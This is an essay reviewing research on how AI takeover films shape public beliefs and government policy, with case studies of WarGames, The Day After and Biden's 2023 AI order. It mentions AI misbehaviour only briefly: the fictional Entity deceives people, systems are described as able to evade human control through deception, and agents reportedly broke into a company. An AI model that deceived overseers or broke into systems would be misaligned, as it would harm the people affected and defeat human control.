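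*Public understanding of artificial intelligence through entertainment media* (Nader, Toprac and colleagues, 2022) reports a spring 2020 survey of 1,222 people in the United States, with quotas to match the census on age, education and gender. People who thought films, television and games depict AI realistically were more likely to see real AI as an emotional partner or an apocalyptic robot than as something that takes jobs or spies on people. This is the most direct evidence here on the two kinds of story, and it fits the complaint that popular films draw attention towards AI takeover and away from AI's effects on work.

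However, this link is hardly surprising, because someone who already expects a robot uprising has good reason to call *The Terminator* realistic. Most respondents also said that AI could replace human jobs, although popular films rarely show this. They probably got this belief from the news, work or history, so a belief about AI can spread widely with little influence from films.

### A film about a helpful robot

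Appel and colleagues ran the only experiment here that randomly assigned people to watch a whole film. In the mid-2010s, long before ChatGPT, they showed 56 students aged 18 to 33 one of two films. Twenty-nine watched *Robot & Frank* (2012), in which an ageing jewel thief with mild dementia befriends the robot that looks after him. The other 27 watched *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a comedy about a man who claims to have built a time machine. The films came out the same summer, were about equally long and had the same Internet Movie Database rating, and the students found them equally absorbing.

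Students who had seen *Robot & Frank* said they had a clearer idea of what robots could do for old people, scoring one point higher than the control group on a scale from 1 to 5. The gap was almost the same two weeks later. But they were not noticeably more willing to use such a robot or to get one for a relative. The difference in willingness was 0.16 points straight after the film and 0.12 at the follow-up, both well within the range of chance.

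Appel and colleagues emphasise an indirect effect of the film. Students with a clearer idea of the robots also tended to feel that robots fitted their own principles, and those who felt this were more willing to use one. But the researchers randomly assigned only the film, so students who already liked the idea of a robot carer may have had a clearer picture of it for that reason. The researchers also suggest that a clearer picture could put some people off, which would help explain why the overall effect was close to zero.

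The experiment was small, so the true effect on willingness could be anything from a fall of about a third of a point to a rise of about two thirds. The strong result was that one film gave students a lasting sense that they understood a technology hardly any of them could have encountered. The questions measured how clear the students felt, not whether they were right, and a film with a murderous robot might produce the same confidence.

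### Sixty students in Budapest

For *Envisioning AI futures*, Vicsek and Pinter (2026) interviewed 60 students at universities in Budapest, 30 between October 2021 and April 2022 and 30 between October 2024 and February 2025. The students were 19 to 23 years old, none studied science, technology, engineering or mathematics, and only 15 said they liked science fiction. The interviewers asked each student to imagine a very bad future with AI and robots, and a very good one, without worrying about how likely they were. They asked separately what the student actually expected. This matters because someone can picture a robot war in detail and be sure that it will never happen.

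Fifty of the 60 students interviewed brought up science fiction without a prompt. Eight said it had not influenced them, but seven of those eight mentioned it anyway. About a third gave a title instead of a description, as Brumfiel did on the radio. When an interviewer asked one student to describe a very negative distant future, she answered, "Like the Matrix!" Some students who had never watched the films had also picked up the plots from jokes, the internet and friends. One said, "I haven't seen Terminator, and even I am influenced by it."

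Few of the students treated the films as forecasts. Six called science fiction entirely unrealistic, two called it highly realistic, and most of the rest thought it exaggerates real problems. They typically placed its disasters 100 to 200 years away. A few had reacted against the gloom of the films and become more positive about AI, which Vicsek and Pinter call a boomerang effect. The researchers worry that people may dismiss a real danger because it resembles a film, as Eden argued about the Terminator, or see no reason to act now on a danger they think is two centuries away. The interviewers had given the students some encouragement to think so far ahead, though, by asking about the next 50 to 100 years.

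Students described good futures in much less detail than bad ones. They hoped for better health care, safer countries, and robots that cook and wash the dishes, and often said nothing more. More than half said the bad future was easier to talk about. Vicsek and Pinter call this difference the AI futures imagination gap, and attribute it to a lack of stories to draw on rather than a lack of hope. The few films students mentioned as positive were *Star Wars*, *Her* and, surprisingly, *Elysium*, perhaps because of its medical beds.

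The bad futures had uprisings, machine dictatorships and new social orders, while the good ones were mostly like the present with better appliances. In the good futures that Vicsek and Pinter quote, no one mentions who would own the robots or what people would live on once robots did the work. On the bad side, one student described people sitting at home with nothing useful to do, as in *WALL-E*, but that fear about work concerned purpose, not pay.

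Science fiction may not cause the gap between how people describe good and bad AI futures. One student pointed out that a future where everyone is happy has less potential for drama, and that is true of any subject. Vicsek and Pinter did not ask for good and bad futures for other subjects, such as medicine or cities without AI. If people describe those just as unevenly, the gap comes from how they imagine the future in general, and paying for a few hopeful AI films would do little to close it.

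In the 2021–22 interviews, many students had used nothing more advanced than Siri, and films were often their main source of ideas about AI. By the 2024–25 interviews, many had used ChatGPT or the image generator Midjourney, and they drew more on that experience. They talked more about misinformation, lost jobs and unfair decisions by AI. The earlier students had often assumed that machines could not be truly creative, but this assumption had largely disappeared by the second round. Some of the later students thought ChatGPT made the old films more believable, while others thought it showed how much the films exaggerate.

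If this is right, using AI may make people think about economic risk more than any film has. But each round had only 30 students, the second round used different students from the first, and Vicsek and Pinter don't give counts for the change. Other events between 2022 and 2024, including extensive news coverage of AI and jobs, could also explain it. And 60 young university students in Budapest can't represent Hungary or the audience for *The Terminator*.

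### Why these studies can't show what films do

ChatGPT came out in November 2022, so the later half of the Budapest interviews is the only part of this research done when ordinary people were using such systems.

| Study | When | Who | What the researchers assigned at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appel and colleagues | Mid-2010s | 56 students | Which of two films to watch |
| Young and Carpenter | Published 2018 | 1,000 Americans | The wording and order of questions |
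| Brewer and colleagues | March and autumn 2020 | 1,936 Americans, then 1,205 | Nothing |
| Nader and colleagues | Spring 2020 | 1,222 Americans | Nothing |
| Vicsek and Pinter | 2021–22 and 2024–25 | 60 students in Hungary | Nothing |

The last column matters because people choose what they watch. Suppose a survey covers 1,000 people, 400 of whom have always found technology alarming. Of these 400, 80% worry about an AI takeover and 75% watch takeover films. Of the other 600, 20% worry and 25% watch. Even if the films have no effect on anyone, the survey will find that 60% of viewers worry (270 of 450), compared with 31% of non-viewers (170 of 550).

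Because people choose what they watch, a survey can miss a real effect of fiction as well as show a false one. Science fiction fans might start out fonder of technology than other people and become more fearful because of what they watch, and the two could cancel out. Brewer and colleagues partly dealt with this by interviewing the same people twice and accounting for their earlier attitudes. But the interviews were only six months apart, and for someone who has watched science fiction since childhood, most of any effect would have happened before the first one.

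*Centering Public Perceptions on Translating AI Into Clinical Practice* reports on focus groups from 2023 about AI in health care. One participant recalled probably first hearing of AI through Arnold Schwarzenegger's films, which seemed to represent "a fantasy world". It is hard to say whether the films taught someone like this to fear AI or not to take it seriously, and asking people how often they watch science fiction would not show which.

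Real incidents in 2026 have made it harder to separate the effect of films from that of news. Someone who became more worried about AI over the summer might have watched a film, read about the Hugging Face break-in, or heard a journalist explain the break-in with a film. News can also lead people back to films, as when Brumfiel rewatched the ending of *Ex Machina* shortly before speaking on NPR. Incidents may also change how viewers respond to old films. A student who in 2021 put the machine uprising two centuries away might find the same film more believable after reading about agents that broke into a company. The 2020 surveys may therefore understate the effect of films now, or overstate it if people who use AI every day no longer need films to imagine AI.

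### A trial that could show an effect

Researchers could film the warehouse story twice with the same cast, building and budget, making the machine the villain in one version and the owner the villain in the other. They would randomly assign volunteers to watch one of these versions, a film of similar length without AI, or a documentary with the same facts about warehouse software. Comparing either version with the film without AI would show whether it changed viewers' beliefs. Comparing it with the documentary, as Appel and colleagues recommend, would show whether the story had an effect beyond the information in it. Several films of each kind would be better than one, because a single actor's performance could otherwise explain the result.

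The researchers would ask people what they know about AI, how worried they are about AI takeover and job losses, how they rank the two, and which policies they support. They would ask some weeks before the film, so that the questions don't reveal the study's purpose, then right after it, two weeks later to detect effects that grow over time, and six months later.

A rough formula gives the number of people needed for an 80% chance of detecting a real effect:

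people per group ≈ 16 / d²

Here d is the difference between two groups' average answers divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much individual answers vary. Braddock and Dillard's average corresponds to a d of about 0.4, which takes 100 people per group to detect reliably. A film about something people have already heard a lot about might have half that effect, which would take 400 per group, or 1,600 across four groups. Appel and colleagues had about 28 per group, enough to reliably detect a d of about 0.75 or more. Brewer and colleagues reached 62% of their sample again after six months, and with the same dropout the trial would have to start with about 2,600 volunteers.

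News of a real incident would reach all groups equally, so it could not create a difference between them, but it might make the films more or less persuasive. Running the trial in several rounds, months apart, would help show whether it does.

Volunteers in a trial watch what they are given, whereas people normally choose which films to see. When a studio releases a real takeover film, researchers could instead send free tickets to a random half of a large sample and compare everyone who got a ticket with everyone who did not, whether or not they saw the film. Suppose that 50% of the ticket group and 10% of the other group see it, and that average worry about takeover ends up at 5.2 in the ticket group and 5.0 in the other, on a scale from 0 to 10. The tickets raised viewing by 40 percentage points and worry by 0.2 points, so seeing the film raised worry by about 0.2 / 0.4 = 0.5 points among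 the people who went because of the ticket. This assumes that the tickets affected worry only by getting people to see the film, and did not themselves prompt people to read about AI, for example.

Either trial could measure the effect of one more film, but not the effect of forty years of *The Terminator*, because researchers would struggle to find people who had never heard of it to serve as a control group.

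## Do stories of catastrophe draw attention away from economic harm?

Some critics of takeover stories object mainly that talk of extinction diverts attention from biased decisions, lost jobs and an unfair division of the gains from AI. This claim became common in the summer of 2023, after leading AI scientists and executives signed a statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war as a global priority. In June, *Nature* published an editorial telling people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday". *Big bang, low bar*, an article that disputes the editorial, quotes its conclusion that "fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive".

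The editors also thought that such talk suited technology companies. A company that sells software for screening job applicants would probably rather discuss a superintelligence that might one day exist than a lawsuit about its current software. The distant danger costs the company nothing today, and it makes the company's products sound powerful and its engineers look like the experts governments should consult. The takeover version of the warehouse story is also more comfortable for the owner, because it makes the owner one of the machine's victims.

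Stories of catastrophe could draw attention away from economic harm even if the existential risk is real and nobody is lying, because attention is limited and catastrophe is more exciting than a pay cut. In July 2023 Blake Richards and three other researchers wrote in the magazine *Noema* that people and institutions can attend to only so much and take cues from each other about what deserves attention, so everyone can end up looking at the same thing. They were worried about attention to climate change, nuclear war and pandemics, but the mechanism would apply equally to wages. Good stories would strengthen it. One scholar whom Chubb and colleagues interviewed said that the "wonderful stories" in books by Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom make superintelligence easy to talk about, which doesn't mean that it is the greatest risk.

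Critics often treat three different claims as one. The first is that people who become more afraid of extinction become less concerned about jobs. The second is that fears of catastrophe draw the attention of the media and governments away from other problems. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* reports that the UK House of Lords took this view when it said that apocalyptic fears must not distract policymakers from more immediate problems. The third is that these fears draw away money and staff. Joy Buolamwini, who founded the Algorithmic Justice League to campaign against bias in AI, made the last two claims in October 2023, when she said that putting hypothetical harms first "shifts the flow of valuable resources and legislative attention".

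Any of these could be true without the others. For example, a legislature with time for only one hearing on AI might devote it to runaway machines, while a charity that doesn't follow the news keeps funding research on wages.

### Three experiments with headlines

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) provides the best evidence on individual worry. It reports three online experiments with 10,800 people, none of whom took part twice. The first recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and the third 4,800 Americans in June.

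The researchers randomly assigned people to four groups. One group read five headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Another read five about AI's immediate risks, and a third read five about its benefits. The control group read nothing. The items were based on real news, which the researchers had ChatGPT rewrite in the style of the *New York Times* to keep the writing consistent across topics.

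Participants then rated existential risks, immediate risks and benefits. In the first study they rated how capable AI is of causing each outcome. Hoes and Gilardi later decided that this question mixed likelihood with impact, so in the second study they asked separately how likely each outcome was within ten years and how significant its impact would be. The third study included all three questions. The table shows how much the existential headlines changed people's ratings.

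| What people rated | Scale | February | May | June |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1 to 5 | +0.28* | | +0.25* |
| The same | 1 to 10 | | | +0.31 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1 to 5 | +0.18* | | +0.12 |
| The same | 1 to 10 | | | +0.14 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 1 to 10 | | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate harm | 1 to 10 | | −0.42 | +0.11 |

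The asterisks mark effects that remained statistically significant after the researchers adjusted for testing 69 hypotheses, since a few of that many will look true by chance.

Five headlines raised people's belief in AI's capacity for catastrophe by about a quarter of a point out of five, with no consistent sign that concern about present harms fell. In February, that concern rose. All groups thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harm than catastrophe, and more likely to do so, but rated the potential impact of the two about equally.

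Only the fall of 0.42 in May supports crowding out, and it narrowly missed significance after the adjustment. Hoes and Gilardi found a slight rise in June with a larger sample. The two results differ by more than chance would usually produce, so differences between the studies may have contributed. Half of the people in May were British, and each person rated one statement about each kind of outcome, whereas in June everyone rated all the statements. The average of the two studies, weighted equally, is a fall of about 0.15 on a ten-point scale, which is small and could easily be zero.

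In a University of Zurich press release, Hoes said that discussing long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of alertness to present ones. This claim is more cautious than the paper's title and closer to what the experiments can support.

### What headlines can't settle about films

Hoes and Gilardi's category of "immediate risks" included bias, misinformation and job losses. People ranked job losses among their most pressing concerns, but the effects in the table are for immediate risks as a whole. If the headlines had lowered worry about jobs and raised worry about deepfakes, the two changes could have cancelled out in the average.

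The ratings also didn't require participants to choose between dangers. Someone can rate every danger 9 out of 10, but can't read every article or attend every meeting. The experiment compared people who read existential headlines with a control group that read nothing, so the headlines didn't displace other news. On a real front page, an article about extinction takes space from something else, and this experiment would not detect any crowding out that happens there.

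The texts in the headline experiments were short and looked like news. A film lasts two hours and is openly invented, so it could affect people more strongly or less strongly than the texts. Participants in the experiments answered questions about the next ten years, but some films are set a century or more ahead, and the students in Budapest whom Vicsek and Pinter interviewed did not usually take such stories as predictions. A film might lead viewers to think of AI as a problem for later generations, and so make them less alert to an AI system that cuts wages now. But a distant setting could also make crowding out less likely, because a disaster in 2200 is unlikely to distract people much from next month's rent. Whether either effect exists, and which is larger, is an open question.

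### Do worries about AI rise together?

People who take the risk of extinction seriously often reply that worries about a technology normally rise together. A new reason to fear AI seldom makes the old ones look weaker, and it may make a person more suspicious of the whole industry. The February result fits this, since headlines about existential risk also raised belief in AI's immediate harms. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist and one of the best-known critics of AI hype, used to accept the distraction argument. He has since said publicly that he was wrong about its effect on individual opinions, and that he doesn't think advocacy groups have crowded each other out either. He pointed out that safety and ethics groups have often benefited from each other's work, although they rarely cooperate willingly.

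The reply is weaker for professional advocates. Someone who gives a politician five reasons to regulate AI may find that the politician ridicules the least plausible one and ignores the other four. A vivid takeover story can supply the reason that is easiest to ridicule, which was Eden's complaint about the Terminator. Committed campaigners are also more likely than casual readers to dismiss each other's causes. Some people worried about extinction make the crowding-out claim in reverse, saying that campaigns about bias made "safety" a toxic word among Republicans in Washington and left officials unwilling to hear about anything else under that name.

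### Agendas and grants

Whether a government neglects one problem for another depends partly on whether you measure the hours it spends on each problem or each problem's share of the total. Suppose a legislature spends 10 hours a year on AI, 8 of them on jobs and 2 on loss of control. After a frightening film, it spends 20 hours, divided equally. A campaigner for workers could complain that the share for jobs has fallen from 80% to 50%, but the time spent on jobs has risen from 8 hours to 10. The extra hours came from other subjects, perhaps roads. If the total had stayed at 10 hours, an equal split would have cut the time for jobs to 5. The argument over whether such films draw attention away from jobs is therefore largely about whether the total grows.

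Attention to economic and other present harms from AI seems to have grown in 2023. President Biden's executive order on AI, issued in October after months of headlines about extinction, covered bias, fraud, privacy and displaced workers. Members of Congress proposed bills on workers' rights, deepfakes and electoral interference. After spring 2023, people searched Google more often for "algorithmic bias" and "AI ethics", though less often for "lethal autonomous weapons". ChatGPT confounds this evidence because it drew attention to everything about AI at once, and attention to present harms might have grown even more without the talk of extinction.

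The AI Safety Summit Britain hosted that November is better evidence for the critics. Three of its four roundtables on risk covered subjects related to existential risk, and the fourth combined democracy, rights and fairness. The organisers said existing international bodies and national governments could handle the other harms better. That division of labour is reasonable if those institutions do the work. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential agendas like this one can create a "visibility gap" around harms that researchers have documented.

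There is less evidence about money, but it suggests that attention to catastrophe has not drawn funding away from work on present harms. In 2021 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $570,000 over five years, and in August 2023 it gave $1.33 million over three, nearly four times as much per year. Its grants to the Distributed AI Research Institute, which also works on present harms, rose from about $330,000 a year to $550,000. In November 2023 ten American philanthropies promised more than $200 million for work of this kind. But foundations take months to decide on a grant, so some of these decisions may predate the headlines. These recipients are also known mainly for work on bias and accountability, so the figures show little about money for research on wages. There seem to be no similar figures for staff, where competition is probably most direct because a researcher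 can do only one job.

*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) breaks the claim that talk of extinction distracts from present harms into causal steps and questions each one. Such talk is supposed to have increased hype and investment, but a simpler explanation is that ChatGPT caused the investment, which then caused the talk. The talk is also supposed to have made technology executives more prominent. The paper grants that executives who resist regulation and propose to regulate themselves could certainly distract from present harms, but questions whether talk of extinction made them prominent. That seems right to me about the causes, although a company can take advantage of a distraction it did not create.

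### Do economic stories move people?

Even if catastrophe stories don't push economic worries aside, stories about economic harm might be too weak to strengthen those worries. Researchers have not tested whether *Manna* or *Elysium* strengthens them. The nearest test used stories with the opposite message, in which ordinary people work hard and become rich.

In *Entertaining Beliefs in Economic Mobility*, the political scientist Eunji Kim studied whether what she calls "rags-to-riches" programmes help to explain why Americans still believe in upward mobility although it has declined. These are American reality shows such as *Shark Tank*, where small entrepreneurs ask investors for money. They have huge audiences, and *America's Got Talent* often drew seven times as many prime-time viewers as Fox News.

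She ran one experiment online with 763 people in 2016 and another with 203 people in 2018 at farmers' markets, flea markets and summer festivals in New Jersey and Pennsylvania. For the second, she drove a truck with two small viewing rooms to each site and paid each person $10. Participants watched a clip of under five minutes, either from one of four rags-to-riches shows or from a programme in which an expert calms an aggressive dog. They then said how much they agreed with statements such as "Anyone who works hard has a fair chance to succeed".

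On a scale from 0 to 100, the rags-to-riches clips raised belief in mobility by 5.5 points online and 6.8 points in the truck. Republicans and Democrats who saw the dog clip in the truck differed by about 11 points, so a few minutes of television shifted belief by more than half the gap between the parties. Online, the clips raised Republicans' belief by 15 points and Democrats' by only 1. The truck sample was too small to show reliably whether the effect differed by party. In further field experiments, Kim found that the shows made people more likely to credit the rich with hard work, more tolerant of inequality and less supportive of redistribution.

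She also surveyed 3,004 Americans in 2018. People who regularly watched six or more of these shows scored 4 points higher on belief in mobility than people who watched none, after she adjusted for income, party, other viewing and many other factors. This is weaker evidence than the experiments because people choose what they watch, but the result is consistent with them.

Stories about money can therefore change beliefs about the economy, and even about policy, at least for a short time. But Kim's shows feature real people and have happy endings, and the online clips worked best on people who already agreed with the message. The audience of a story like *Manna* has to accept something less comfortable. Alesina, Stantcheva and Teso found in 2018 that people supported redistribution more after receiving pessimistic information about mobility, though Kim notes that studies outside experiments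 have not found this pattern.

Her results also suggest that economic stories about AI may compete with shows like *Shark Tank* as well as with stories of catastrophe. A viewer who has watched hundreds of hours of *Shark Tank* may respond to a film about warehouse pickers by thinking that the workers should start a business. Nothing in *The Terminator* would give her that idea. If entertainment does weaken support for sharing the gains from AI, talent shows are at least as plausible a cause as films about killer robots.

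### Jobs and extinction in the polls

Pollsters usually find much more worry about jobs than about extinction when they ask Americans about both, but the results depend heavily on how they word the questions.

| Poll | What it asked | Jobs | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov for Anthropic, November–December 2025 | Which of 20 possible harms people worry about | 64% (job loss) | 27% (rogue AI destroying civilisation) |
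| ABC, Washington Post and Ipsos, October 2026 | Whether the growth of AI brings a "high risk" of each outcome | 65% (many jobs eliminated) | 33% (human extinction) |
| AP-NORC, published October 2026 | How important it is for the government to act on each | About 80% (protecting workers) | About 80% (keeping AI under human control) |

The first poll is the largest, with 51,993 people. Anthropic (2026), the company that makes the AI system Claude, published the results and counted people as worried about a harm if they were at least "somewhat worried". Job loss ranked first in every state, and people worried more about humans misusing AI than about AI "going rogue". The Decoder's *Over half of Americans fear losing both their jobs and their independent* reports that rogue AI ranked last of the 20 harms. Anthropic has an interest in how people see these risks, but this ranking does not obviously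 make the company look good.

The Budapest interviews in the previous section suggested that using AI might draw people's attention to its economic effects. But in Anthropic's figures, 54% of people who used AI at work every day worried about job loss, compared with 70% of those who never used it. This may be because people who like AI use it more, and heavy users may also have jobs they think are safer.

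The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* reports an October poll in which a third of Americans saw a high risk of extinction. The difference between this 33% and the earlier 27% should not be read as a rise, because one pollster asked about worry and the other about risk. Someone can think a 5% chance of extinction is a high risk without worrying much about it.

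Democrats were more likely than Republicans to see a high risk of extinction (40% against 24%) and of greater inequality (66% against 36%). This would be expected if the two worries tend to go together, although party may drive both. The gap on inequality was nearly twice as wide as the gap on extinction, but majorities in both parties saw a high risk to jobs. A film about lost jobs might therefore be well received in both parties, while one about who owns the machines would probably divide them, as Kim's clips did online.

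The AP-NORC poll can't show which priority people rank higher, because it didn't make them choose. Labow (2026), in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, gives the same figure, eight in ten, for both. "Human control" is also ambiguous. One respondent may be thinking of a machine that locks its operators out, and another of executives who answer to nobody. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) describes a survey that avoids this problem by telling people that "AI system" means the behaviour of the system alone, not the decisions of its developers.

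The options a poll offers also affect how highly job loss ranks. *Over 70% of Americans Fear AI Replacing Jobs* (Davis, 2025) reports a Reuters/Ipsos poll of 4,446 adults in which job loss was not the top concern on a list that included political chaos and military uses of AI. When Clearer Thinking asked about 16 worries, misinformation, scams and authoritarian control ranked highest. By contrast, Change Research's *Americans Feel AI’s Impact and Worry About the Future* describes an open-ended question about how AI will change things over five years. About one in five of those who answered raised lost work or the concentration of wealth, more than raised any other theme.

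Polling provides some evidence that stories of catastrophe have not drawn attention away from economic harm. Pew Research Center (2026) asked Americans whether AI would lead to more jobs, fewer jobs or not much difference "over the next 20 years". The share expecting fewer jobs rose from 64% in August 2024 to 71% in June 2026. Over the same period, the idea of AI escaping human control moved from science fiction into ordinary news. Worry about jobs might have grown faster if that idea had received less attention.

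Ron Theusch, a 58-year-old truck driver in rural Minnesota, was interviewed about the AP-NORC poll for the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026). His main fear is losing his job to self-driving trucks, which he pictures running up and down the motorway day and night. He also brought up *The Terminator*, "where the robots came back and killed everybody", and said that people relate to it. He used the film to explain that he doesn't know where AI will end up and can't control it, and he might feel the same way about the trucks.

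## Have films changed what governments do?

A truck driver who thinks of *The Terminator* when he worries about AI can vote and answer a pollster. A president who worries about a film can ask a general to look into it, as Ronald Reagan did in 1983. People who say that fiction changes policy usually rely on stories like Reagan's, in which an official watched a film and the government later did something related. Four questions help to judge them:

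1. Was the official already concerned?
2. Is there a documented path from the film to the decision, such as a memo, a diary entry or a witness who was in the room?
3. Does the policy match the film? A film about a rogue computer could explain a rule about off switches, but hardly one about data privacy.
4. Would the government probably have done it anyway?

The fourth question matters most and is the hardest, since nobody can observe what a government would have done without the film. A film can also affect when a government acts. If a government would have passed a law in ten years and a film made it act in two, the film is responsible for the eight extra years the law is in force.

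Reagan also watched many films that led to nothing. Mark Weinberg, a press aide who often joined the Reagans at Camp David, the presidential retreat, told MEL Magazine that they watched films there on Friday and Saturday nights. Over eight years that adds up to several hundred films, of which people cite one or two as having influenced policy.

### WarGames

In John Badham's *WarGames* (1983), the American military gives a computer control of its nuclear missiles because too many officers failed to turn their launch keys in a drill. David Lightman, a teenager looking for new video games, dials into the computer and starts a game called Global Thermonuclear War. The computer can't tell the game from a real war and tries to win it.

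Lawrence Lasker, who wrote *WarGames* with Walter Parkes, had known the Reagans since childhood, when they came to his parents' dinner parties. He phoned Nancy Reagan's office and arranged a screening, and Reagan watched the film on 4 June 1983, the day after it opened. Kaplan (2016), in *‘WarGames’ and Cybersecurity’s Debt to a Hollywood Hack*, reconstructed what followed from interviews and documents in the Reagan Library. The next Wednesday, Reagan was meeting his security advisers and 16 members of Congress about arms talks with the Soviet Union. He put down his notes, described the plot, and asked John Vessey, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, whether someone could really break into the military's computers. A week later, Vessey told him the problem was "much worse than you think". After 15 months of memos and studies, Reagan signed a directive on computer security, NSDD-145,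 in September 1984.

The link from film to policy is about as clear here as it ever gets, because the film led Reagan to ask his question and his question led officials to start work. But Vessey could answer within a week only because people in the government already knew the answer. Willis Ware, a computer scientist at the RAND Corporation, a think tank that advises the military, had warned in an April 1967 paper that once many people could reach a computer from unprotected places, a skilled intruder could browse its files. Donald Latham, the Pentagon official who drafted the reply to Reagan, was an old friend of Ware's. He had also worked for the National Security Agency (NSA), which had long been breaking into Soviet and Chinese communications, so he assumed that other countries could do the same to America.

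Ware had also helped with the film. Lasker and Parkes doubted that anyone could reach a military computer by telephone, so they asked him. He told them that the computer was supposed to be closed, but that officers who wanted to work from home at weekends would leave a line open. *WarGames* gave the government no new facts, but it made Reagan aware of a concern that Ware had published 16 years earlier, and the Pentagon had to answer Reagan's questions.

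NSDD-145, the White House's *National Policy on Telecommunications and Automated Information Systems Security* (1984), addresses only one of the film's two dangers. It is mostly about foreign intelligence services that intercept messages or get into computers without permission, and none of its instructions deals with a computer in charge of nuclear weapons. It also continues programmes begun under PD-24, a Carter-era directive, so the government had a policy on part of the problem before Reagan saw the film. David Scott Lewis, a hacker who was one of the models for Lightman, told MEL Magazine that because of the film both superpowers took systems offline and put more humans in the loop. He gave no evidence for this, and it would be a much bigger effect than a directive on computer security.

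Congress soon overrode part of the directive by passing a law from Representative Jack Brooks, a Texas Democrat who did not want a spy agency involved with Americans' computers. Kaplan writes that the directive had put the NSA in charge of securing every computer in the country, but for private companies, its text only called for the government to encourage, advise and sometimes assist them.

According to New America's *How Sci-Fi Like 'WarGames' Led to Real Policy During the Reagan Administration* (2018), members of Congress watched clips of *WarGames* at hearings on hacking, and the law they passed evolved into the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, still the main federal law on the subject. But in the summer of 1983 the press also began reporting on the 414s, a group of Milwaukee teenagers who had broken into dozens of computers, including one at the Los Alamos nuclear laboratory. Congress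 would probably have passed a law against hacking within a few years anyway. The film more clearly influenced Reagan's directive, though mainly its timing.

David Kirby, who studies scientists' work on films, calls this sort of influence "the WarGames effect". He told MEL Magazine that scientists often advise film-makers in the hope of scaring the public into supporting their cause. The advisers on *Deep Impact* and *Armageddon* (both 1998) wanted to reduce the "giggle factor" that kept people from taking asteroids seriously, and Kirby thinks the films helped bring about public hearings. Eden, by contrast, thought the Terminator made a serious risk easier to laugh at. The difference may depend on whether experts tell officials who ask that the film could come true. Vessey could say this about hackers, but hardly any general would have said it about Skynet in 1984.

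### The Day After

*The Day After*, a television film about a nuclear attack on Kansas and Missouri, is a useful comparison for AI takeover stories because it also dramatised a catastrophe that had never happened, and because researchers studied its audience. About 100 million Americans watched it on ABC on 20 November 1983. Reagan had watched a tape of it in October and wrote in his diary that it left him "greatly depressed". Four years later he and the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev signed the INF Treaty, which abolished a class of nuclear missiles, and admirers of the film have often given it some of the credit.

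The diary is good evidence that the film affected Reagan's mood. But in the same entry he concluded that America must do all it could to have a deterrent and to prevent a nuclear war, which was already his policy. In November 1981 he had offered to give up the missiles in question if the Soviet Union would do the same, and in March 1983 he had announced the Strategic Defense Initiative, a plan for a shield against nuclear missiles. New America traces some of the language in the speech announcing it to reports from a council led by the science fiction writers Larry Niven and Jerry Pournelle. If so, the writers influenced Reagan as advisers with access to the White House, not through their novels.

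Real events that autumn were also frightening. On 1 September a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner with 269 people on board. In November, NATO's Able Archer exercise included a drill in switching from conventional to nuclear weapons. A declassified NSA history repeats a claim by Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer who spied for Britain, that Moscow thought the drill might be the start of a real attack. Reagan also received a military briefing on America's plans for nuclear war, and later wrote that it resembled the film in several ways. It is very hard to separate the film's effect from the briefing's, and the treaty also depended on Gorbachev, who did not take power until 1985.

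Weinberg told MEL Magazine that it is "just not true" that films influenced Reagan's policies on the Soviet Union and nuclear weapons, because Reagan had formed his views long before. As a loyal aide, Weinberg had a reason to say so, since being swayed by films would make the president look impressionable. He also said that *WarGames* "reinforced" Reagan's commitment to getting rid of nuclear weapons, which is itself a small influence.

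Controversy before the broadcast gave researchers, including the psychologists Janet Schofield and Mark Pavelchak and the political scientists Stanley Feldman and Lee Sigelman, time to question people both before and after it. Broadly, the studies found that the film got people thinking about nuclear war and made them gloomier about surviving one, but barely changed their opinions on defence spending or arms control. Nearly everyone already thought that nuclear war would be terrible, and the film left open how to prevent it. Both campaigners for a nuclear freeze and supporters of deterrence could use it to support their case. Reagan's secretary of state, George Shultz, defended the government's policy on ABC immediately afterwards.

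A film about an AI takeover could easily have the same problem. One viewer might conclude that governments should stop building powerful AI, and another that her own country must build it first.

### Mission: Impossible and Biden's order

President Joe Biden watched *Mission: Impossible – Dead Reckoning Part One* (2023) at Camp David with Bruce Reed, his deputy chief of staff. In the film, a sentient AI called the Entity sinks a submarine and kills its crew. Biden signed an executive order on AI on 30 October 2023. Reed told the Associated Press that if Biden had not already been concerned about AI, he "saw plenty more to worry about" in the film.

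Some headlines claimed that the film had helped to bring about the order, which is more than Reed said. *Biden signing new AI order* (Boak and O'Brien, 2023) describes months of meetings before anyone drafted the order. Biden's science advisers and his Cabinet each discussed AI at two meetings. In June, before the film opened in July, Biden told a group of civil society advocates in San Francisco to take as long as they needed. The order also built on voluntary commitments that the White House had already obtained from AI companies.

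Biden's own experience seems to have mattered more than the film. Reed said that Biden had seen fake AI images of himself and his dog, and had heard software clone a voice from three seconds of speech. Boak and O'Brien report that he prioritized labelling AI content because images and sounds could be faked, and that he wanted to protect older people from scammers who imitate their relatives.

Even here, the film's influence is hard to rule out completely, because the Entity also deceives people with faked voices and images. Another part of the order required developers of the most powerful systems, defined to include those that could evade human control through deception, to share safety test results with the government. That description fits the Entity fairly well, but researchers had been warning about this danger for years, and it was a major theme of the public debate in the spring of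 2023. The order's provisions on privacy, civil rights and workers have no counterpart in the film, but they have an obvious source in the labour and civil rights groups that were pressing the White House to deal with present harms.

Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, the first day of his second term. The Commerce Department had proposed a rule in 2024 to make the reporting of test results routine, but never completed it. So even if the film had caused the whole order, the effect would have lasted less than 15 months. Because an executive order doesn't need a majority in Congress, the next president can cancel it without one.

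Films are also not the only fiction that reaches the White House, since Vice President JD Vance has said that he read *AI 2027*.

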